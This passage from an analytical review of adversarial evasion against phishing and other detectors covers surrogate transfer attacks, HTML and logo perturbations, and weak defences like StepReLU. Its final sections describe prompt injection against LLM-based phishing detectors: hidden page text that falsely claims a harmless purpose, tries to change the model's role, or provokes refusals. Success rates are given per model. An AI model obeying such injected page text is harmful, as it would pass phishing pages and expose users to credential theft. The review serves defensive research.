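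Demontis and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android apps, some of them malicious. In the digit experiment, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900. As the account predicts, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked almost as well, so an attacker may not need much data. Smoother, simpler surrogates generally worked better than complex ones, which vary more with the particular training examples.

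The Android experiment is closer to phishing because the attack could only add features to an app, to avoid breaking it. The main findings held up, with one exception. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on digits, where an attack could alter nearly every pixel slightly, but much more robust on apps, where it could alter only a few features. A detector's vulnerability can thus depend on which changes the attacker can make.

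An outsider can't use the formula to predict success against a deployed detector, because computing the cosine requires the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which features the target uses. That assumption may be unrealistic for phishing detectors, because some read a page's code and others compare logos.

### How a surrogate can differ from its target

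An attacker has to choose the surrogate's training data and model without knowing what the target's maker chose. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to test models offered by large technology companies. Their DUMB scheme covers three kinds of mismatch: Dataset soUrces, Model architecture (the design of the neural network) and Balance (the proportions of good and bad examples).

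| Case | Data source | Architecture | Balance | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | The attacker has inside information, or both sides used the same public data and model |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | The defender rebalanced public data |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | The defender chose another model, perhaps to save computation |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | The defender chose another model and rebalanced the data |
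| C5 | Different | Same | Same | Each side collected data for the same standard model |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | As in C5, but with different proportions |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | Only the proportions match |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | Nothing matches |

Outside the white-box case, attackers don't know which row they are in. The scheme also helps readers interpret laboratory studies, because a high transfer rate in C3 is weak evidence of a high rate in C8, which is probably closer to the situation of someone attacking a commercial product.

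Alecci and colleagues trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and ran almost 13,000 tests. Attack success fell most when the surrogate and target had different architectures, and many attacks nearly stopped working. All three architectures date from 2015 or earlier, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

Class balance in the target's training data also mattered. In one task, when the target had learned from four times as many examples of one class as the other, the strongest attack easily disguised the rarer class as the common one but rarely managed the reverse. This asymmetry would help a phisher, who wants phishing pages to pass as legitimate, if the detector was trained on realistic proportions, with very few phishing pages. Research datasets, such as PhishLang's, are often closer to an even split.

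Alecci and colleagues also concluded that simple surrogates aren't always best, and took this to contradict Demontis and colleagues. The two findings may not conflict, because Alecci and colleagues measured complexity by the number of parameters in three architectures, while Demontis and colleagues had warned that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

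### Sixty deepfake detectors

Many detectors are built from public pretrained models, so an attacker can often start from the same one. The best controlled evidence on whether this helps the attacker comes from deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or AI-made.

An earlier study of these detectors, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), used four of the DUMB cases and found that attacks still worked when models and data differed. Its five detectors were too few to separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and training data. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors, combining six architectures with two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training images.

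Mamede and colleagues altered 2,000 fake images to fool each of 60 detectors, then tested the altered images on the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attack methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for alterations that survive small rotations, shifts and added noise. They counted only images that the target had originally caught, so their success rate is a transfer rate in the sense used here.

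To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared pairs of models that shared it with pairs that didn't, keeping the architectures and training data the same. They tested the other characteristics the same way.

| What surrogate and target share | Gain in transfer rate, AutoAttack | Gain in transfer rate, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 points | 13.48 points |
| Pretraining | 9.39 points | 21.25 points |
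| Training data | 3.19 points | 19.03 points |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.73 points | 7.12 points |

Shared pretraining helped both attacks, by about 8 to 11 points for AutoAttack and 16 to 26 points for CW-EOT (95% confidence intervals). This suggests that a model keeps some of its original weaknesses after further training for a specific job. But the benefit varies too much between attacks to summarize in a single number.

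The average transfer rate was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT, although both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the surrogates themselves. Someone who tried a single surrogate and got a typical result might have concluded that the target was fairly robust.

Mamede and colleagues then asked how many images would get past a target if the attacker could use the best surrogate for each image. When they excluded surrogates that had the target's exact architecture or whose training images included all of the target's, the average success rate was 64.48%. It rose to 96.37% when they allowed every other detector as a surrogate. A failed attack from one surrogate, or even the average success rate over many, can therefore badly understate how vulnerable a detector is.

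But an attacker should expect less than 64.48% from one attempt. Even after the exclusions, each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so the two attacks produced 60 or 80 altered versions of every image. To find out which ones work, the attacker has to submit them to the target, and each failure is a flagged query. A phisher may not need to know in advance and could send out many versions, accepting that most will be blocked, but this could be expensive if each version needs its own domain.

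The detectors were also rather weak, with an average AUC of 75.3% on the full mixture of fakes. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing would get 50%. Since Alecci and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily to less accurate models, more accurate detectors might have been harder to fool. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once and did not measure gradients, so their results are consistent with the gradient account but don't test it directly.

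### Surrogates that copy the target's verdicts

An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can train the surrogate on the target's own verdicts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) did this with three hate-speech detectors while repeating an earlier study. Two of the detectors, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's omni-moderation, were live commercial services. The surrogates were built from the public language models BERT and RoBERTa, and they agreed with their targets on about 92% to 95% of the texts held back for testing.

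Becker and colleagues then altered texts until the surrogate no longer flagged them, and sent each result to the target once. On a fresh sample of 120 texts, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against the surrogates but only 21% to 53% against the targets. Across all three samples, success against the targets ranged from about 19% to 60%.

Such faithful copies could still be mediocre surrogates because two models can agree on ordinary examples even when different changes would alter their verdicts. For example, one phishing detector might check only for suspicious words in the address, and another only the login form. Most phishing pages have both, so the detectors would agree on nearly every page. Yet their gradients would be at right angles, and cleaning up the address would fool the first detector without affecting the second.

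The choice of surrogate can matter a lot, as it did for TweetHate, the third detector. On the same 120 texts, attacks built on the RoBERTa surrogate fooled it 52% of the time and those built on the BERT surrogate 21%. The 95% Wilson intervals, 43% to 61% and 15% to 29%, don't overlap. The RoBERTa surrogate agreed with TweetHate on 94% of texts and the BERT surrogate on 92%, so an attacker could not have foreseen such a large difference from their agreement rates.

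A word-replacement attack that queried the target directly worked much better, succeeding against 88% to 99% of the same texts, but it used an average of 207 to 307 queries per text. The surrogate route used only one query per text at the end, but the attacker first needs the target's verdicts on the training texts. The full training pool had 7,282 texts, about half of them hateful, so collecting those verdicts from a service that punishes violations could mean thousands of flagged queries. Surrogates trained on fewer texts generally transferred less well. Collecting verdicts is less of an obstacle when they are freely available, as they were for the researchers who copied a mail filter made by the security company Proofpoint.

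Becker and colleagues also found a flaw in the original study's sample. Six of its 120 texts scored below the threshold used to judge the attacks on OpenAI's older detector, so they counted as successes before anyone had altered them. Including phishing pages that the target already missed would be the same error. There is also some doubt about the other successes, because paraphrasing often removed the hatred or changed the group it was aimed at. The team read ten altered texts for each direct attack and found that, for most attacks, 70% to 100% were still as hateful as the originals.

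### What carries over to phishing

The deepfake and hate-speech studies give good reason to expect that shared pretraining also helps attacks on phishing detectors. To evade a detector like PhishLang, an attacker could build a surrogate on MobileBERT, the public model PhishLang uses. The inherited weaknesses that Mamede and colleagues suspect would then help the attacker. But their percentages can't be applied to phishing detectors, because their attacks made tiny adjustments throughout an image. That is possible for a logo or a screenshot but has no close equivalent in a page's address or code. The hate-speech results are probably a better guide to phishing emails than to web pages, since they involve changes to words that people have to read.

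The gradient formula also needs some adjustment for web pages, where it makes more sense to compare how each feasible edit changes the two detectors' scores. An attack should transfer well if the edits that most reduce the surrogate's score also reduce the target's. This comparison works even if one detector uses code and the other uses screenshots, although large edits can interact in ways that a first-order approximation ignores.

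A deployed detector may also use evidence that no edit to the page can change, such as the domain's reputation. Suppose this evidence adds 3 to the score of the page in the worked example, raising its margin from 2 to 5. A change of size 1 to the page can lower the score by at most 4, so even a white-box attack on its content would fail. In a laboratory test of the content model alone, the same page would count as a successful evasion.

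## Laboratory tests of research phishing detectors

Testers who run a research detector on their own computer avoid most of the problems of testing live systems. They know whether the model processed a page, they can usually see its score, and a test can't put the page on a blocklist. They also choose the training data, the threshold and what the attacker is assumed to know, and the results depend heavily on those choices.

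### Detectors that read a page's code

In *Multi-SpacePhish*, an extension of their 2022 study *SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024) ranked attacks by the resources a phisher would need. They built 18 detectors by combining two collections of pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (35 mostly from the address, 22 from the HTML, or all 57). The 12 attacks fall into four families, each with one version aimed at the address, one at the HTML and one at both.

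| Family, cheapest first | What the phisher needs |
|---|---|
| Cheap website attacks | Control of their own page and a rough idea of what detectors look for |
| Advanced website attacks | The same, plus exact knowledge of how the detector computes the targeted features |
| Preprocessing attacks | Access to the software that turns a page into features |
| Machine-learning-space attacks | Access to the finished feature values just before the model reads them |

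The low-effort attacks take about a dozen lines of code and no queries. Yuan and colleagues put the typical loss of detection from them at 3% to 10%, but it varied widely. On one collection, DeltaPhish, the low-effort attack on both address and HTML cut the detection rate of logistic regression, the simplest of the three algorithms, from 0.86 to 0.36. A random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 0.95 to about 0.8. On the other collection, the random forest showed no statistically significant loss (*p* = 0.22). The test could have missed a small loss, so Yuan and colleagues overstate the result when they call such detectors immune.

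Some of the attacks made phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original DeltaPhish pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the phisher had guessed wrong and made the addresses look more suspicious.

Yuan and colleagues retrained every detector 50 times on different random samples, which is unusually careful. But they made all the altered pages in each collection from the same 100 phishing pages, so the repetitions measure how much the results depend on the training data, but not on the choice of pages.

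The 2024 extension added 37 changes to the HTML, 24 of which need only control of the page. One of them, which visitors can't see, cut the random forest's detection rate on DeltaPhish from 0.945 to 0.037. It takes as little effort as the original attacks, so the losses in the 2022 study were modest partly because of which easy changes the researchers tried. Changes that visitors would easily notice generally had much less effect.

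Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, let the attacker choose changes by querying the detector. They designed 14 new kinds of HTML change that leave the page looking and working as before, and added them to changes from SpacePhish. Their search tries the changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the detector's score. It then applies the repeatable ones in rounds and keeps the best result from each round. They tested it on six detectors like those in SpacePhish, again with 100 phishing pages from DeltaPhish, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of legitimate pages.

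| Algorithm | Features | Detection rate, original pages | After SpacePhish's cheap HTML attack | After the query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | HTML | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | HTML and address | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | HTML | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | HTML and address | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | HTML | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
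| Logistic regression | HTML and address | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The random forest with all features would have seemed robust if tested only with the lower-effort attack, but about 30 queries were enough to defeat it. A detection rate of zero on 100 pages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, which leaves little doubt about the result for these detectors.

Thirty queries is far fewer than the hundreds that verdict-only attacks on images usually need. One reason is that the detectors returned a score, which most deployed layers don't. Another is that the attack was less black-box than Montaruli and colleagues suggest. They treated the features as unknown to the attacker, but they had studied the published definitions of the detectors' 22 HTML features and designed changes to defeat each one. A phisher facing a detector with private features would have to guess what to change,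 and many guesses would fail.

### Changing the numbers instead of the page

Many laboratory attacks work only in feature space, changing the numbers that represent a page without changing the page itself. Turning the altered numbers back into a working page is difficult, and researchers call this the inverse mapping problem. For example, an attack could set the length of the address to zero, but no web page has an address that short.

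Features also depend on each other. Shortening an address can remove suspicious characters, but links that used to point within the site may then count as links to another site. Yuan and colleagues tried to predict such side effects when they designed their preprocessing attacks, but their predictions did not fully match the effects of changing real pages.

They nevertheless defend feature-space tests because a phisher who has taken over a device with a detector on it could write the feature values directly, which avoids the inverse mapping problem. That is true, but someone with that much control over a victim's device has easier ways to steal a password than putting up a fake bank page. I therefore expect these attacks to matter less for ordinary phishing, and Yuan and colleagues also rate them as requiring the most resources.

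Feature-space results call for caution because they can overstate or understate the danger from an ordinary phisher. All the HTML-only detectors trained on DeltaPhish failed when the attack rewrote the finished HTML features, but changing the page itself did much less damage. In the later experiments, however, the most effective change to a page did more damage than attacks that assumed access to the detector.

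Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used feature space to ask how cheap evasion could be. Their data, a public collection from 2015, describes 11,055 sites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or 1 (typical of legitimate sites). Raising a value has a cost *C*. One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units for one that takes several weeks, such as building up a domain's reputation. The minimal evasion cost of a phishing site that the model catches is

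MEC(*x*) = the smallest *C*(*x* → *x′*) for which the model labels *x′* legitimate

Allagan and colleagues computed the minimum cost of evasion exactly by exploring combinations of changes in order of cost. The median was 2 for all four types of model they tried, which ranged from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. A cost of 2 corresponds to moving one easily changed feature from −1 to 1, or two such features by a single step each. Between 82% and 96% of the changes, depending on the model, involved just three features. The most commonly changed features concerned the page's links, forms and security certificate.

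They conclude that the cost of changing features limits robustness more than the choice of model does. Their formal argument for this is weaker than their experiment. They prove that if a share α of detected sites can evade with a single change of the lowest possible cost, then at least a share α has that minimal evasion cost. This nearly restates the definition, and α can differ between models. With all 30 features, α was about 0.31 at a cost of 1, so the proposition does not explain why the median cost was 2. The similarity between the models is an empirical finding about four models trained on the same data.

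Features that are hard for attackers to change did help under some conditions. Allagan and colleagues trained detectors on eight features, most of them hard to change, and ruled out the most difficult changes. Three of the four models then resisted every attack within the budget on 17% to 19% of sites. Accuracy on unaltered sites fell from between 95% and 97% to about 90%, which would be a serious drawback for a browser maker. The certificate feature was still easy to change, and nearly all the successful attacks began with it.

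Allagan and colleagues call their attacker conservative because they allowed only changes that make a site look more legitimate, and a phisher with more options could do at least as well. That reasoning holds only if a phisher can make each modelled change to a real page independently of the others and at the assumed cost. The researchers did not build any altered pages, and they acknowledge that the dataset is dated.

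### Logo detectors on real phishing pages

Changing a page's HTML without changing its appearance has no effect on a detector that uses only a screenshot. To evade a logo-based detector, a phisher has to change the page's appearance, even if the change is too small for people to notice.

These detectors miss many real phishing pages even without a laboratory attack. Ji and colleagues collected pages from addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. They grouped similar screenshots and took at most 1,000 from each group, so that a few large campaigns would not dominate. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They gave seven visual detectors the same knowledge of brands, tested them on these pages, and reported a 20.7% loss in performance compared with results on curated datasets.

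| Detector | What it compares | Phishing pages caught | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logos, plus a check for a login form | 52.23% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 60.97% | 16.24% |
| Involution | Logos | 64.02% | 3.96% |
| PhishZoo | Logos with whole screenshots | 78.25% | 93.92% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 40.13% | 13.52% |
| EMD | Screenshots | 29.51% | 26.36% |
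| DynaPhish | Logos, plus a web search | 22.03% | 0% |

DynaPhish's searches are slow and expensive, so its detection rate comes from a sample of 4,190 pages. The false positive rates come from 25 monthly snapshots of each of 100 popular legitimate sites, so they are less precise than rates from 2,500 different sites would be.

PhishZoo looks like the best detector only if we ignore its false positive rate, shown in the last column. The study's introduction gives this rate as 93.2%, but the count in the results is 2,348 of 2,500, or 93.92%. PhishZoo flagged legitimate pages more often than phishing pages, and when it caught a phishing page of a brand it had learned, it named the right brand only 12.78% of the time. We would learn very little from an attack that made such a detector miss more phishing pages.

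Many misses came from outdated logo lists. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos for the same brands, Phishpedia's detection rate on those brands rose from 74.46% to 87.97%. A tester using the old list could easily mistake a miss caused by a rebranded logo for a successful attack, which is another reason to compare each altered page with its original.

### How well attacks on logos transfer

For the robustness test, Ji and colleagues took the genuine pages of 110 brands, altered their logos and paired the pages with lookalike addresses, such as ones that replace a letter with a similar digit. A detector should flag all of these combinations as phishing.

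Some of the alterations came from an attack that Lee and colleagues published in 2023. The attack changes a logo in ways that people are not meant to notice, using two surrogate models, ViT and Swin. Both are vision transformers, neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Phishpedia and PhishIntention match logos with a different kind of network, so these alterations test whether the attack transfers between architectures.

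Each row below covers the same 1,321 combinations of page and address. Ji and colleagues published only the totals before and after each change. If some pages became easier to catch, the attack must have hidden more of the others than the drop in the total shows. The drop therefore gives a minimum for the conditional success rate, which in the last two rows is the transfer rate.

| Change to the logo | Caught by Phishpedia | Minimum success rate | Caught by PhishIntention | Minimum success rate |
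|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 894 | – | 316 | – |
| Removed | 151 | 83% | 10 | 97% |
| Blurred | 426 | 52% | 122 | 61% |
| Attack built on ViT | 696 | 22% | 266 | 16% |
| Attack built on Swin | 820 | 8% | 296 | 6% |

The attacks are transferable, as Ji and colleagues say, but most of the pages that the detectors originally caught may well have remained detectable. ViT was the better surrogate for both targets, perhaps because its gradients were closer to theirs, though nobody measured that. The 1,321 combinations come from only 110 screenshots, so small differences between the surrogates may not hold for other brands.

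PhishIntention caught few of the unaltered pages, probably because it flags only pages that ask for login details and some of the 110 were ordinary home pages. Ji and colleagues left the real addresses in place for the other five detectors, so their results don't include a comparable baseline.

Crude changes hurt detection far more than the transferred attacks did, but they may also make a page less convincing. Ji and colleagues checked 500 altered images by hand to see whether the changes were easy to recognise, but acknowledge that they did not test the images on users. It is therefore unclear how many pages with a missing or blurred logo would still count as evasion attacks.

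Newer image generators, such as diffusion models, might alter logos in ways that are visible but still convincing. Ji and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Hao and colleagues that changes fonts and uses a diffusion model to create altered logos that keep their meaning. Ji and colleagues instead tested an older neural network that restyles lettering, and Phishpedia still caught 347 of 492 combinations (70.5%). The test covered only 41 logos and had no separate baseline, so it provides little evidence about diffusion models.

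### Three faults in earlier robustness tests

Several logo-based detectors had appeared to resist attacks almost completely. *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the tests of three of them and of the screenshot-based VisualPhishNet. It identified three faults, each affecting three of the four detectors.

The first is gradient masking. Neural networks often use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The developers of Phishpedia, PhishIntention and DynaPhish replaced it with a staircase version:

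StepReLU(*x*) = max(0, α⌈*x*/α⌉)

Here α is the width of a step and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If α is 0.1, inputs of 0.31 and 0.39 both give 0.4. The output doesn't change within a step, so the gradient there is zero and gives a standard attack no direction to follow. But the weakness remains, and an attacker can find a direction by using ordinary ReLU to compute the gradient. Researchers had warned about defences of this kind since 2018.

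The second fault is that some developers tested their detectors against weak attacks. They used old methods, or did not consider an attacker who knew about the defence. PhishIntention's test also contained a programming error. The code stopped tracking objects on the page once the attack had disguised them, but the detector often recognised them again later.

Third, the developers tested individual neural networks but not the whole phishing detector. PhishIntention and DynaPhish both start with an object detector, which finds logos, input boxes and buttons in a screenshot. A second model matches the logo to a brand, and a third decides whether the page asks for login details.

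Roh and colleagues first attacked the three models separately, with full knowledge of each:

- The object detector found nothing at all in 95.6% of 901 altered screenshots.
- The logo matcher failed to recognise the brand on 87.9% of 28,856 phishing pages.
- The login-page classifier missed 84.1% of 29,496 phishing pages.

The original tests had reported success rates of about 0% with StepReLU in place. That is strong evidence against StepReLU as a defence, but it doesn't show how well an outsider's attacks would work, because these attacks used the detectors' own weights.

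### Attacks on the whole detector

Roh and colleagues then ran three attacks on DynaPhish as a whole. The first hides every object from the object detector. The second lets it find the logo but misleads the two later models. The third covers part of the logo and requires no knowledge of the detector.

| Attack | Models the attacker knows | Pages caught before | Pages caught after | Recall after | Minimum conditional success rate |
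|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects | Object detector | 3,812 of 5,000 | 174 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Mislead the later models | Logo matcher and login-page classifier | 1,554 of 2,000 | 654 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Cover part of the logo | None | 1,554 of 1,963 | 945 | 0.48 | 39% |

Recall is the share of phishing pages that the detector catches. The figures of 0.03 and 0.33 are for attackers who know important parts of the detector. Roh and colleagues argue that this is realistic because the object detector's design is public. But a company could train the same design on its own data and get different weights, so the attack would have to transfer to the company's model. The attack that needs no knowledge of the detector covers the logo. Most of the several ways of covering it had little effect, and the most effective one reduced recall to 0.48.

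Adding more models to the detector gave less protection than we might expect, because the later models depend on the first. The login-page classifier relied heavily on the positions of the boxes that the object detector had drawn. In one case, it classified a blank image as a login page when Roh and colleagues gave it the boxes from a real one. When they hid all the objects, it missed 9,975 of 10,000 login pages. DynaPhish's web search only reduced the success rate of the attack on the logo matcher from 87.9% to 84.2%. In one example, a search for a small bank returned the logo of a large company that was running an event with the bank.

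Roh and colleagues could not run these tests fully end to end because the phishing sites had already gone offline. They could not test DynaPhish's attempts to follow links to a login page or to log in with made-up details, so they assumed that the login check always worked, which favours the detector. The altered pages also had a faint pattern that people might notice. Roh and colleagues suggest that a phisher could hide it from visitors, but they did not test this on anyone.

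### Blurring the image first

A simple defence against tiny changes to an image is to blur it slightly before the detector examines it. When Roh and colleagues did this, the share of altered logos that evaded the matcher fell from 98.5% to 27.1%. The share of altered screenshots in which the object detector found nothing fell from 95.6% to 0.3%. Blurring also made the object detector slightly less accurate on unaltered screenshots, lowering its score on a standard measure from 56.8 to 53.3.

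The starting success rate of 98.5% is probably too high. Roh and colleagues counted 25,370 misses among the 25,753 pages that the matcher had originally caught, but they also reported 25,370 as the total number of misses among all 28,856 pages with a detected logo. Both counts can be right only if the matcher caught all 3,103 pages it had previously missed, which is hard to believe. If it still missed all of them, the success rate among the pages originally caught was 86.5%. The defence made a large difference in either case.

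It is less clear how long that difference would last, because an attacker who expected the blur could look for changes that survive it. Roh and colleagues used a similar approach to make their attacks survive resizing but did not try it with blurring, so their test of the defence has one of the weaknesses they criticised in earlier work.

### From research detectors to deployed ones

A 2022 competition run by security companies, which let entrants submit pages to eight HTML-based detectors, is the closest these studies come to a commercial setting. Yuan and colleagues tried one invisible change on the competition's ten phishing pages. The average score fell from about 0.9 to 0.02 for two of the detectors and to just over 0.5 for another two, but barely moved for the remaining four. Other changes worked better on some of those four. A phisher who had tested the first change on only one detector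 could have been completely wrong about its effect on the others.

Laboratory tests can show that a design has a weakness, or that a defence such as StepReLU doesn't work. They can also compare designs fairly by running the same attack on each. But they can't establish how often an attack would succeed against a deployed detector whose features, weights and threshold are private. The success rate measured in the laboratory could be higher or lower than the real one.

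A deployed detector may be harder to evade because it returns no score and can use evidence from outside the page, or easier to evade because its threshold for flagging a page is higher. Montaruli and colleagues allowed their detectors to flag 1% of legitimate pages. At that rate, a million visits to legitimate pages would produce about 10,000 false warnings, far more than a browser maker could accept.

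Yuan and colleagues doubt that most phishers would bother with elaborate attacks, since a page becomes useless once it is on a blocklist and most people who see it won't fall for it. If they are right, tests of easy changes to a page are a better guide to ordinary phishing than tests that assume the attacker knows a model's weights. Determined attackers with a valuable target might still find the extra work worthwhile.

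Roh and colleagues expect their attacks to transfer to deployed detectors, because companies may also build on public pretrained models. They did not test this, and Ji and colleagues' transferred attacks on logos only modestly support it. But those attacks came from surrogates with a different architecture, and a phisher who guessed the right pretrained model might do considerably better.

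## Laboratory tests of detectors built on large language models

Roh and colleagues had to assume that companies build logo detectors on public pretrained models. The underlying model is easier to guess when a detector uses a large language model, because many such detectors send pages to a commercial model that anyone can pay to use. A phisher can test pages on the same model but won't know what instructions the detector's maker gave it or what other checks the detector runs. Language models can also mistake text on a page for instructions, a weakness that older detectors lack.

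### How a language model reaches a verdict

The detector loads the page in an automated browser and saves its address, HTML and screenshot. The HTML is often too long to process in full, so most developers trim it. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, removed scripts, styling and other parts that reveal little about a page. This brought 96% of their pages below 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Goldenits, König and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection*, kept at most 5% of each page's HTML in their main experiment, prioritizing links, images and descriptive metadata.

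The detector then sends this material to the model with a prompt that explains the task and the answer format. Some detectors ask directly whether the page is phishing, while others ask which brand the page represents and then whether the address belongs to that brand. In *From ML to LLM*, Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested a two-step detector and found that the second step can fail even when the first succeeds. In one case, the model correctly identified Yahoo as the brand on an imitation page but then accepted the lookalike address as Yahoo's own.

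### Six language models on ordinary phishing pages

Ji and Kim compared seven language models and published phishing verdicts for six of them. The 19,131 phishing pages came from addresses reported between January and September 2024, and the 243 legitimate sites belonged to brands that the phishing pages imitated. Models could also answer "uncertain". For comparison, they ran Phishpedia and PhishIntention with updated brand lists.

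| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Phishing pages rated uncertain | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites rated uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 7 (2.9%) | 54 (22.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 15 (6.2%) | 11 (4.5%) |
| Llama | 70.1% | 0.2% | 16 (6.6%) | 0 |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 29.6% | 3 (1.2%) | 75 (30.9%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 47.2% | 0.3% | 96 (39.5%) | 105 (43.2%) |
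| Janus | 13.9% | 73.1% | 2 (0.8%) | 123 (50.6%) |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 0.2% | 3 (1.2%) | 0 |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.2% | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |

The two commercial models caught more than twice as many phishing pages as the logo-based detectors, but their usefulness would depend on how a browser handles pages the model is unsure about. If the browser let those pages through, GPT-4.1 would catch 93.9% of the phishing pages and flag 2.9% of the legitimate sites. If the browser warned users about them too, GPT-4.1 would catch 99.1% and flag 25.1%.

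With only 243 legitimate sites, the false positive rates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 5.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 3.8% to 9.9% for Gemini, so we can't be sure which has the lower rate. PhishIntention flagged just one site, but its true rate could be as high as 2.3%. Showing by the same method that a detector's rate is below 0.1% would take more than 3,800 legitimate sites with no false alarms. The sample is large enough to rule out DeepSeek-VL2 for use in a browser, but not to approve any of the others. It also contains only official sites of imitated brands, and a model might wrongly flag the sites of obscure small businesses more often.

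These models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may well do better, but a sample this small couldn't show that their false positive rates are low enough.

### PhishOracle

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether language models handle altered pages better than older detectors do. Their tool, PhishOracle, turns legitimate pages into imitation phishing pages by making random combinations of 17 kinds of change to their code and appearance. The language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced several times.

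| Detector | Input | Recall on ordinary phishing pages | Recall on PhishOracle's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot | 97.25% | 79.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HTML | 73.83% | 67.55% |
| Stack model (decision trees) | Address and HTML | 98.32% | 70.86% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88.35% | 72.89% |
| Phishpedia | Screenshot | 81.63% | 40% |

Gemini did best on the altered screenshots, but we can't tell how much of the 18-point drop in its recall came from the alterations. The ordinary phishing pages came from PhishTank, while PhishOracle made its pages from legitimate ones. The screenshot test was also small, with 170 altered pages made from 82 originals, and VisualPhishNet was tested on only 107 of the altered pages. A recall of 79.51% doesn't correspond to a whole number of pages out of 170, so the team may have left some out.

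Unlike many laboratory studies, this one tested the altered pages on people, who on average mistook about 48% of them for legitimate pages. But PhishOracle's changes weren't designed to exploit a language model, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that are.

### Text that a model mistakes for instructions

A language model receives its maker's instructions and the page's contents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the maker's instructions, but this training isn't fully reliable. In prompt injection, a phisher exploits this weakness by adding text to the page, worded as an instruction or as a fact about the page. The phisher can place the text where visitors are unlikely to notice it, so the page can remain just as convincing to people.

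Developers checked their own detectors for this early on. *KnowPhish* (2024) reported "certain robustness" in a test with 200 phishing pages, and *PhishAgent* (2024) reported similar success with 500.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested prompt injection much more thoroughly. They assumed that the phisher controls everything on the site, including its address, but has to keep the page working and the added text inconspicuous. Their attacks fell into five classes:

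- false claims that the page has a harmless purpose
- attempts to change the model's role or standards
- text meant to make the model refuse the task
- requests that spoil the format of the answer
- text meant to waste the model's time and computation

The researchers wrote 25 messages and put each in eight parts of imitation login pages for ten brands, which made 2,000 pages. They also altered each of 25 real phishing pages in nine ways. Before the alterations, every model had caught all the pages. An attack counted as successful if the model then returned anything other than a phishing verdict.

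Each model worked with a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt and a defence called InjectDefuser.

| Model | Imitation pages: minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Defence | Real pages: minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
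| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

With the minimal prompt, ready-made messages worked at least 39.9% of the time against every model, without any queries or surrogate. False claims of a harmless purpose were the most effective class, succeeding 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. Messages in text that visitors can't see generally worked better than messages the model had to read from the screenshot. Better vision may make a model more vulnerable, because the model can read injections in faint text that it would once have missed.

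Some of these successes would be easy to prevent. Koide and colleagues counted refusals and malformed answers as successes because they can break an automated system, but a detector's maker could treat them as a reason to suspect the page and send it to another detector. That wouldn't help when the model returns a well-formed answer that the page is legitimate.

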